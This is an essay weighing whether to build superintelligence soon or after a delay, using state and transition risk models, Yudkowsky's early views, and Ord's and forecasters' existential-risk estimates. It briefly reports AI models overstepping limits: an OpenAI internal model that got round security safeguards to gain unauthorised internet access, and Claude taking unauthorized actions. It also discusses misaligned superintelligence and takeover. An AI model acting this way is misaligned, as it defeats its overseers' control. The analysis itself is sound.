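# Whether to create superintelligence sooner or later, given the risk that human institutions fail

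## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who think it possible disagree about whether anyone should build it soon. A developer that launched it in the next few years would risk releasing a system that has harmful aims and that nobody can stop. If the world waited, people would continue to face wars, pandemics and bad government without the help a well-behaved superintelligence might give. Either course could end in disaster, so showing that one is dangerous does little to settle which is better.

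*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes the trade-off in delaying superintelligence. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe. But superintelligence could also reduce most other threats, so delay prolongs humanity's exposure to them, especially to threats from future technologies such as advanced synthetic biology.

Companies now face a version of this choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). On the same day, the leaders of its rival OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Neither company is stopping. They prefer the word "pacing", according to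 Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Four terms

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Menezes 2016, *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*). A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A single system that could outdo the best neurologists at curing Alzheimer's disease, the best diplomats at negotiating a treaty and the best engineers at writing software would be a fair example. The definition covers only the system's abilities, not its goals.

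Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that conflict with what people want or need. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) retells Bostrom's stock example of a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible. The system might begin by predicting the stock market and spending the profits on factories. It has no malice, but its instructions set no limit, so it keeps making paper clips. Because it is far cleverer than the people who want to stop it, it eventually turns the whole world into paper clips.

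Existing AI systems have done much smaller things that may be related. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. This is decent evidence that developers cannot yet rely on a model to stay within limits. It is weaker evidence about what goals a superintelligence would pursue, because a model can break a rule while doing a task that people gave it.

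Institutional failure occurs when governments, companies or international bodies do not prevent a grave harm they had the means to prevent. Climate change is a slow-moving example. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that people today have a very good idea that future generations would want much stronger action, but lack institutional mechanisms for taking those generations' interests into account.

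The condition about means matters in less clear cases. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*), and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Misjudging the yield was a scientific mistake that a well-run government might also have made. But the government decided to set off a bomb whose yield nobody had measured, with that many people within reach of the fallout, and that decision looks more like institutional failure.

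An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's early paper *Existential Risks* likewise covers both threats that could extinguish intelligent life from Earth and threats that could destroy its potential. People therefore survive in some existential catastrophes. In Ord's example, a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and nobody is ever able to remove it. Writers call it lock-in when a political or moral order becomes practically impossible to change.

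Castle Bravo comes nowhere near this bar, and a war that killed hundreds of millions would also fall short if the survivors rebuilt. Ord finds it difficult to imagine even very severe climate change destroying humanity, though he would not put the chance of surviving it above about 99%. He worries more about climate change as a "risk factor", because a century of squabbling over who should do what would leave countries less ready for other threats. Much of what people call institutional failure is probably a risk factor in this sense. It makes catastrophe from something else, such as an engineered pandemic, more likely, and it is easy to miss or count twice when adding up separate risks.

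Ord (2020) gives a general reason for this worry in *The Precipice*. He argues that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, and that it lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. In the interview with Fitch, he added more specifically that societies mostly improve by trial and error, but can't try again after an existential catastrophe.

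### Why some risks grow with waiting and others may shrink

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. To illustrate the decision with invented numbers, suppose the untreated disease carries a 1% chance of death each month and the operation carries a 10% chance. Surgeons expect a better technique in a year, which will cut the operation's risk to 5%. A patient who waits for it has about an 11% chance of dying of the disease first. The risk of the later operation brings the total to about 16%, compared with 10% for operating today, so the patient should not wait.

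Now suppose the disease is milder, with a 0.2% chance of death each month, but the operation is as dangerous as before and surgeons are improving it just as fast. The chance of dying during the year's wait is now a little over 2%, and the total risk of waiting and then operating falls to about 7%, so waiting is the better choice.

The disease in this example is a state risk, which grows the longer one stays in a dangerous condition. The operation is a transition risk, a one-off chance of disaster in moving from one condition to another. Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk". The term "transition risk" is Ord's, as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the idea but also lists a 2013 mention by Nick Beckstead.

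State risk grows with time because each additional year adds another chance of catastrophe. An asteroid of a given size, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Bostrom compares this to a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet. He is fairly safe in any one minute, but his total risk grows the longer he stays there. The background hazard, written *h*, is the yearly rate of existential catastrophe from everything except the launch of superintelligence. If *h* stayed at 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1% over ten years and nearly 10% over a century.

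Transition risk, written *r*, behaves differently. As Bostrom remarks, crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. A map of the mines would help a great deal, but it takes time to draw. He gives two main reasons to expect a later launch of superintelligence to be safer: researchers would have longer to work out how to control it, and societies would have longer to become better informed and better at cooperating, if they are in fact moving that way. The rate of safety progress, *a*, is the proportional rate per year at which waiting lowers *r*.

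Nothing guarantees that *a* is above zero. A year in which nobody does useful safety work doesn't reduce the risk from AI, and could even raise it. McAleese lists war and a "hardware overhang" among the things that could do so. An overhang is a stock of computing power that builds up before there is software able to exploit it. When that software arrives, AI improves very abruptly and people have little time to respond. The value of *h* can also change. New weapons or biological techniques could raise it during the wait, and a good treaty could lower it.

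The picture is also simplified in treating the launch of superintelligence as a single event. Superintelligence may instead arrive through many small advances and deployments, as Bostrom concedes, in which case *r* stands for the risk of a whole period. For part of that period, the risk would feel like a state risk.

The distinction by itself favours neither haste nor delay. In 2014 Bostrom judged the existing level of state risk to be fairly low, so a decade's delay at that stage would add little danger and might allow valuable preparation. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book, records an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Amodei argues that something must stop nearly all life from spreading among the stars, because astronomers can detect around 10²² of them and have found no sign of a civilisation doing so. If that obstacle lies in humanity's future, it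 is unlikely to be runaway AI, since an AI that replaced its makers and colonised space would be as visible as they would have been. Other dangers, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, would then deserve more worry than Bostrom gave them. The argument is ingenious but weak, because the obstacle may lie in the past, for example in the origin of life, and because, as one member of the group pointed out, an AI could destroy a civilisation without then spreading through space.

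The EA Forum entry instead leans towards transitions as the main danger. Its argument is that natural hazards tend to be state risks, while man-made hazards tend to be transition risks and make up far more of the total. Most existential risk would then probably come from moving to new conditions. This inference is too quick, because Bostrom's own examples of state risk include nuclear war in a world with no authority above its governments. That risk is man-made and builds up year after year, and it is the kind of danger that leads some people to want superintelligence soon.

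### Whether, when and who

The heart patient has to decide whether to have the operation, when to have it, and which surgeon to trust. The same three questions arise about superintelligence, and people often argue for an answer to one as though it settled another.

Whether to build superintelligence at all is a separate question from when to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If so, their disagreement with people who want it soon is largely about the date. Similarly, even if launching superintelligence today would be better than never having it, launching it in twenty years might be better still.

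When to create superintelligence depends on how fast the risks change. McAleese concludes that delay will tend to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but only while waiting makes AI safer. If the transition risk stayed at 30%, humanity would have no reason to prefer launching in ten years to launching now, assuming it launches at all. The order of inventions also matters. Bostrom argued in 2014 that superintelligence could protect people against advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), but that nanotechnology would give no comparable protection against superintelligence. On that view, it would be better for superintelligence to come first, and the order might matter more than the year.

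An AI that does exactly what its makers intend can still do great harm if they intend the wrong things, so who should build it is also a separate question. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people and institutions it empowers use it for the common good. Misalignment belongs to the control problem. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved that problem and could still bring about Ord's world in chains.

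Who builds superintelligence also affects how long anyone can wait. Bostrom imagines a team whose AI works but needs another six months of work to make it safe. A team far ahead of its rivals can take the six months. In a close race, a team that stops to do the work may lose its lead to a less careful developer. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

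## The argument for building sooner, premise by premise

People who want superintelligence soon because they distrust human institutions don't have to believe that launching it would be safe. Like the patient with severe heart disease, they only have to believe that waiting is worse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Present institutions leave humanity with a substantial background hazard.
2. An aligned superintelligence, one whose aims do not conflict with what people want or need, would remove most of that hazard.
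3. Waiting lowers transition risk too slowly to compensate for the hazard that builds up in the meantime.
4. People should therefore build superintelligence sooner.

Whether safety research compensates for the risk of waiting depends on how fast it makes a launch safer and how large the background hazard is. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety research would cut that to 19%. If superintelligence would remove the whole background hazard, waiting is better as long as that hazard is below about 1.2% a year. If the research would only cut the launch risk to 19.9%, the threshold falls to about 0.12% a year. So someone who thinks very badly of the world's governments can still want to wait because they think safety research is going well.

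Different evidence would defeat each premise. Reliable estimates that the yearly risk from failing institutions is very low would defeat the premise about institutions. A long list of wars and botched policies doesn't establish that premise, because the world recovers from most of them. The premise that superintelligence would remove the risk fails if the worst dangers come from people who already know what to do but don't want to do it. The premise that waiting would do little to make superintelligence safer fails if researchers are steadily making AI safer, or if governments are getting better at handling it.

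The argument also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence eventually. If people could refrain from ever building it, they could avoid the transition risk altogether. In that case, launching now might be better than launching in twenty years but still worse than never launching.

### Racing nanotechnology

In the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, though he now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list message, he wrote that people could only choose between dying in a nuclear or nanotechnological war and bringing about a "Singularity", the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Another member of the list, den Otter, wanted to enhance human minds gradually instead. Yudkowsky answered that this would take at least a decade, that he couldn't rely on the world surviving that long, and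 that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

Later that year Yudkowsky told another correspondent, Billy Brown, that he wanted AI mainly to beat the nanotechnologists. He feared "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that consume everything on Earth. He thought slowing the technology down would only hand it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. Brown found the scenario implausible. He thought even a fairly specialised molecular assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest. They were still arguing in January 1999, when Yudkowsky predicted in *Re: Major Technologies* (1999) that researchers would naively publish what they knew and somebody would then destroy the world with it. Brown replied that people in the field had thought hard about how to avoid this.

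In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated when each technology would arrive at the current pace if none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020 and gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, so he expected nanotechnology to come first unless somebody sped up AI. He thought extra investment could speed it up enough, and set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He put copying human minds into computers at 2040, too far behind to catch up.

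He thought the danger lay largely in institutional failure. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons at top speed and then use them for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that the new weapons would lack them. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise. Yet he had no plan to improve the institutions, and one of his rules was to avoid being sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics.

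In this early version, every premise takes an extreme form. Doom is nearly certain, and only superintelligence can prevent it. Waiting gains nothing, because in 1998 Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence's starting conditions would have little effect on how it turned out. If that were true, safety research could hardly reduce transition risk, and the conclusion that we should launch at once would follow easily.

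Nick Bostrom's early papers are more cautious. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wrote that it would be desirable to develop superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology as a whole, which would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them.

A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of his argument for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. He argued that somebody will probably develop superintelligence sooner or later if it is feasible, so humanity will face that risk anyway, and getting nanotechnology first would add a second one. If each carried a 20% risk, an invented figure, the total would be 20% if superintelligence came first and removed the danger from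 nanotechnology, and 36% if it came second. Bostrom concluded that the best course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

But great care takes time, and the argument gives no reason to hurry if dangerous nanotechnology is fifty years away. Governments could also try to ensure that superintelligence arrives first by delaying nanotechnology instead of speeding up AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended delaying the development of biological weapons for as long as possible.

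### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky reversed his position in 2002 and described the change in two essays in 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traces it to a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the general idea of an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process could steer towards anything, depending on the goal its makers gave it, and greater intelligence would improve its steering but not its goal.

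He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity. It would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

The other essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, is about the arguments he had used to justify going ahead. He had acknowledged that he might be making a fundamental mistake and had given careful reasons for tolerating that risk, but those reasons would not have saved anyone. He also realised that he was not "being graded on a curve", because even the safest project in a race can still kill everybody if it isn't safe enough. A reader commented that outrunning other risks only matters to someone who can provide a better outcome.

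Yudkowsky changed his mind about how dangerous launching a superintelligence would be, and about how much that danger depended on work done beforehand. This did not require him to think better of governments or to stop worrying about nanotechnology, so someone who accepts his old view of human institutions can also accept his new view of AI.

Yudkowsky's old view of the hazard has not held up well either. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the EA Forum, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnological catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, and he put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more. Our survival is only weak evidence against that forecast, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. But the technology didn't arrive either, and people would have noticed if it had. By Yudkowsky's own later account,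 he would have killed everyone if he had met his deadline with anything like his 1997 design. The danger he wanted to avoid did not appear in the period he forecast.

This is one man's record, but he was following the argument's premises closely. Another forum post, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, suggests that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology has guided his work at each stage of his life. That criticism also counts against his present confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, so it does little to help either side.

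### Other reasons for haste

If every government became competent and peaceful tomorrow, the background hazard would fall sharply, and the argument from institutional failure would lose most of its force. People often conflate this argument with three others for building superintelligence soon, which would survive to varying degrees.

The argument from ageing and disease doesn't depend on institutions failing, because people die of cancer under good governments too. It is also the main argument of Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström highlights the paper's sentence about the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. Bostrom calls superintelligence risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and by that condition he mostly means ordinary human mortality. Citing the paper as evidence that bad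 institutions justify haste is therefore a mistake, because its conclusion depends mainly on mortality from ageing and disease.

Another argument for building sooner is that a rival state will otherwise build superintelligence first. This gives one country a reason to beat another, but it doesn't give humanity as a whole a reason to hurry, and an enforceable agreement between the rivals would address the concern. The argument also depends on whether the rival is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of intense competition between the United States and China, but says China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American rush could prompt China to start racing.

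Some people welcome superintelligence as humanity's successor. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, separates this hope from the hope that AI will protect humanity. It found five speakers who argued that superintelligence could solve threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and four who argued that AI could carry life from Earth to other worlds. Human extinction would mean that AI had failed as a protector, but not necessarily as a successor. Yudkowsky showed a trace of the hope for a successor in his 1998 message, where he wrote that he might find it acceptable if the world were "scoured bare" and a superintelligence then flourished, though he doubted that anyone else would.

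### Whether intelligence can cure political failure

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve, and his examples included poverty and environmental destruction. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, disputes this. Such problems seem intractable partly because huge numbers of people and organisations, who habitually act in their own short-term interest, would have to behave differently. A solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable to everyone and quick enough to matter, and there may be no such solution. The chapter also expresses doubt that superintelligence is near, but the point about coordination would hold even if superintelligence arrived next year.

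Climate change gives this view some support. An adviser who told governments to burn less coal would be telling them something they know.

But political will depends partly on cost. A government that refuses to close its coal plants because of the expense might do so if it had a cheaper replacement, which greater intelligence could help invent. The draft chapter concedes that a superintelligence might find a cheap answer to climate change that is easy to put into practice, though it sees a significant chance that it would not. The case looks stronger for engineered pandemics, because an effective vaccine protects people without requiring rival governments to trust one another.

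War is a harder case. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. They may fail to reach it because each misjudges the other's strength, or because neither trusts the other to keep its word. Better analysis could correct the misjudgements, and better monitoring could make promises more credible. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that surveillance and information technology could make necessary regulation easier to enforce. But neither analysis nor monitoring would do much to stop a ruler who gains personally from war. If each government had its own obedient superintelligence, they would all get better at fighting as well as negotiating.

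Superintelligence could also put new strains on the institutions it is supposed to help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns against leaving every problem for an aligned superintelligence to solve, since some problems will arise early and some opportunities to act will close early. It says AI could improve how a society works out what is true, but could also distort that process. It also expects change to come much faster than human institutions can handle, with little time for long deliberation or for trial and error. Governments may not manage to agree on the rights of digital minds within a year, given that some have failed to agree on a carbon tax in thirty years.

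A superintelligence might be able to end the danger of nuclear war whatever governments wanted. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" among the technologies that a superintelligence might develop. Using them would override political institutions, and whoever controlled the superintelligence would have power that nobody could check. Yudkowsky and Brown disagreed about such power in 1998. Yudkowsky said he would trust an AI over any human being. Brown trusted no single being with unlimited power, and thought people would fare better if many individuals of roughly equal strength kept one another in check.

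The claim that superintelligence would remove most of the background hazard is fairly plausible for dangers that have a technical defence. For dangers that come from conflicts between governments, the claim seems to hold only if the superintelligence rules. If it only advised governments, it might leave half the hazard in place, and the hazard would then have to be about twice as high to justify building it equally soon. A superintelligence that ruled might remove nearly all of the hazard, but it would create a new danger of lock-in.

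### Now, later or never

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the claim that humanity must gamble on superintelligence to enjoy its benefits. They would consider it a great tragedy if nobody ever created smarter-than-human minds. But they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to do the job properly. They write that somebody who feels ill at high altitude should find another path down the mountain, not jump off a cliff. Their alternatives include ordinary biomedical research and narrowly focused AI that speeds it up.

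This objection is a good answer to anyone who lists the wonders of superintelligence and then asks whether humanity should give them up forever. It also answers the younger Yudkowsky, who asked in 1998 why people should put off a choice that some generation would have to face anyway. A later generation might know how to make that choice safely. The objection is weaker against the numbered argument, which already compares launching now with launching later. Its list of alternatives is more useful there. For example, if narrow AI could produce better vaccines during the wait, it would lower the background hazard and weaken the case for hurrying.

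Bostrom replies that even a temporary delay does harm. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He means death from ordinary causes, but the point also applies to institutional failure, because each year of delay is another year of background hazard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would allow for slowing or stopping AI progress for a period that could last decades. Over thirty years, a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 3% chance of catastrophe, and a hazard of 0.5% a year to about 14%.

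There are also options between building superintelligence now and waiting decades. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best strategy was to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and then pause briefly before full deployment. According to the treaty proposal, much harder alignment problems are likely to appear only in very advanced systems, which is a reason a late pause might be useful. But the proposal calls for halting development before that point, on the grounds that humanity could not recover from a failure at that level.

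Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence could be trusted to save them. They deny that this is true now, because they expect a superintelligence to kill the same people. How much people lose by waiting therefore depends on the transition risk. If that risk is 95%, a superintelligence launched today has only a 5% chance of rescuing anyone from bad government, so people lose very little by waiting. If the risk is 20%, the chance of rescue is 80%, and even a temporary delay could do them great harm.

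## Estimating the yearly risk of waiting under present institutions

How much people lose by waiting also depends on the background hazard, *h*. Most published estimates cover a whole century, or the years up to 2100, but anyone weighing a delay of five or ten years needs a yearly rate. If *h* stays constant, the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century is

P = 1 − exp(−100h)

A risk of 0.01% a year compounds to about 1% over a century, 0.1% to about 10%, and 1% to about 63%. A risk P over a century corresponds to a yearly rate of h = −ln(1 − P)/100, so a risk of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year.

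Nature contributes very little of this risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammals, that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. If *h* is 0.1% a year, nearly all of it must come from human activity.

### Where the hazard comes from

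No authority stands above the governments that own nuclear weapons, so everyone's safety depends partly on agreements that those governments often fail to maintain. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord gives the example of New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian warheads. The incoming Biden administration renewed it just before it would have lapsed. The treaty allowed no further renewal and expired in February 2026. Ord thought a new arms race was likely because the two countries had a terrible relationship and were fighting a proxy war in Ukraine. Private funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had also shrunk by 2024, because the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of it, had pulled out.

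In 2026 the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to disaster, stands at 85 seconds to midnight. This is its closest setting ever, according to the newsletter article *Existential Risk*, but nobody can convert it into a probability. A nuclear war also might not be an existential catastrophe. Ord knew of no established way for a war with existing arsenals to kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation, though much larger arsenals might change that.

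On engineered pandemics, governments fail by allowing scientists to make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible while spending little on defence. Covid is the obvious example, although it was never an existential risk and nobody knows whether it came from a laboratory. Ord describes credible investigations as about evenly split. Either way, he reports, this kind of research carried on much as before, and Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected one to take at least a couple of years. World Health Organization members also adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, though they postponed the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens.

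Ord's larger worry is that biotechnology is getting easier to use. Very few people want to kill everyone, but the chance that one of them has the means grows with the number of people who can do advanced biology. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog series that criticises high estimates, he said this number could become "thousands or millions of times larger". That is a good reason to expect more attacks, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because an attacker would also have to reach isolated populations and defeat every quarantine and vaccine.

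Other new technologies could be dangerous because no institution has to find out whether an invention is catastrophic before people use it. The 1954 American bomb test Castle Bravo shows how badly this can go. As of 2026, nobody has built the self-copying machines that Yudkowsky feared in the 1990s. The main reason to worry about this group is therefore that inventions of the last century brought several new ways to kill large numbers of people, and more may follow in the next.

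Lasting totalitarian rule begins when the courts, parliaments and armies that could remove a ruler fail to do so. In North Korea one family has held power since 1948. But other countries remain outside the regime's control, and foreign armies have ended other totalitarian regimes, including Nazi Germany. Under the global totalitarian rule that Ord calls a "world in chains", there would be no foreign armies, and *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, adds that surveillance and indoctrination would make resistance impossible. No government in 2026 is close to controlling the world. The estimate should be the chance that one gains that control and then keeps it indefinitely.

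### The main estimates

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are personal judgements that he reached while researching the book. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with misaligned AI at about 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists his other estimates: about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity, and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes dystopia and nanotechnology. If the risks are independent, everything except AI comes to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year.

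More than half of that 9% comes from the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group, for which there is the least evidence. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If they were all wrong in the same direction, *h* could be as low as 0.03% or as high as 0.3% a year. According to the post, even that much precision may not be possible for such events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a more systematic attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, experts on particular dangers debated with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive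 arguments.

| Estimate | What it counts | Stated risk | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 in a century | 0.18% |
| Ord, without AI | Existential catastrophe | 9% in a century | 0.09% |
| Tournament experts, all causes | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters, all causes | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% |
| Tournament experts, nuclear war | Extinction | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |
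| Tournament superforecasters, nuclear war | Extinction | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.001% |

The tournament's totals include AI, so the corresponding values of *h* would be lower. But the forecasters were estimating extinction, which excludes lasting totalitarian rule.

Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which dangers matter. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. According to figures in the comments on the announcement, the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. This disagreement affects the case for haste, because a superintelligence could probably do more about pandemics than about wars.

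The forecasts behind these medians vary enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, another forum post, converts 157 of the tournament's extinction forecasts into yearly rates. The forecast at the 95th percentile, about 0.86% a year, is nearly 70,000 times the one at the 5th. The median is 0.029%, but the mean is 0.165%, almost six times as high. The mean is the right measure of expected risk over the next few years if every forecaster gets equal weight, but a few very worried forecasters largely determine it.

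Some of the spread may reflect how people answer such questions. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds such as "1 in 10,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the answer format would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. The experts were also an unusual group, in that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Worry about existential risk is common in that movement.

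The groups' forecasting records so far give little reason to trust one over the other on long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scored the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by then. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. The next batch of questions is due to be resolved in 2030.

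A value of *h* between 0.01% and 0.1% a year fits most of these figures. Someone who uses 1% a year is more pessimistic than about 95% of the tournament's forecasters, even though the forecasters' totals include the risk from AI. That person should be able to name the danger that accounts for the difference.

### Whether the hazard will rise or fall

Ord's figures for the century include dangers from technologies that nobody has invented yet, so the hazard today may be well below the average. Suppose *h* starts at zero and climbs steadily, with the century's total risk still at 9%. The first ten years then add only about 0.09% to the total, compared with 0.9% under a constant hazard. A short delay now could therefore add a tenth of the risk that the average implies, and the same delay late in the century would add nearly twice as much as the average implies.

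Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to expect the yearly risk to rise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If it had been possible to make one by baking sand in a microwave oven, Bostrom argues, civilisation might not have survived the discovery. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

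If he is right, *h* will rise with each dangerous invention and fall only when institutions improve. That strengthens the case for creating superintelligence sooner if it would supply the missing protection. But superintelligence is itself an invention that could prove dangerous. A world government strong enough to stop every lone attacker would also be more able than any present government to bring about Ord's world in chains, so reducing one part of *h* could increase another.

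Kenzi Amodei's argument from the empty sky could imply a far higher hazard. The Great Filter is the obstacle that keeps civilisations from spreading through space, and *Superintelligence 27* gives a further reason to think it lies in humanity's future. The universe contains many more civilisations at humanity's stage if the early stages of life are easy than if they are hard. On one theory of how to reason from one's own existence, people should therefore expect to live in a universe where the early stages are easy. If so, something must stop almost all of those civilisations later, since the sky looks empty.

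A filter in our future would require dangers much deadlier than any in the table. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, about nine in ten civilisations would survive a century, which does almost nothing to explain why we see no others. A member of the reading group concluded that the filter is more likely to be in the past, because the known dangers look far too weak. That seems right, since a future filter would have to be an unknown danger that destroys nearly every civilisation. Even if the filter is in the future, we can't derive a yearly risk from it, because it could be centuries away.

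Other writers expect the hazard to rise and then fall, so that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that the value of surviving this century depends heavily on that later fall. If every century carried a 20% risk forever, humanity could expect to last only about five centuries, and surviving the present one would gain it little. So a high *h* makes a rescue extremely valuable only if a long period of safety follows.

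Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain why faster technological progress might be safer. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, which grows without limit, and all technologies speed up together. Total risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−X). The risk at each level of technology is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there, so doubling the speed of progress halves the risk. If progress stopped, the hazard would stay above zero forever and catastrophe would eventually be certain. They write that returning the world to 1924 might lower the yearly hazard, but people would then have to relive the following century's nuclear standoffs.

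That model gives no reason to think the hazard ever falls, so they add a government that can give up some consumption to buy safety. The yearly hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. Both exponents are positive and β is larger, so technology raises the hazard, but giving up consumption can more than offset the increase. A poor society keeps all its consumption and accepts the hazard. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so it gives up a larger share. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard rises and then falls towards zero. Economists have drawn a similar curve for pollution.

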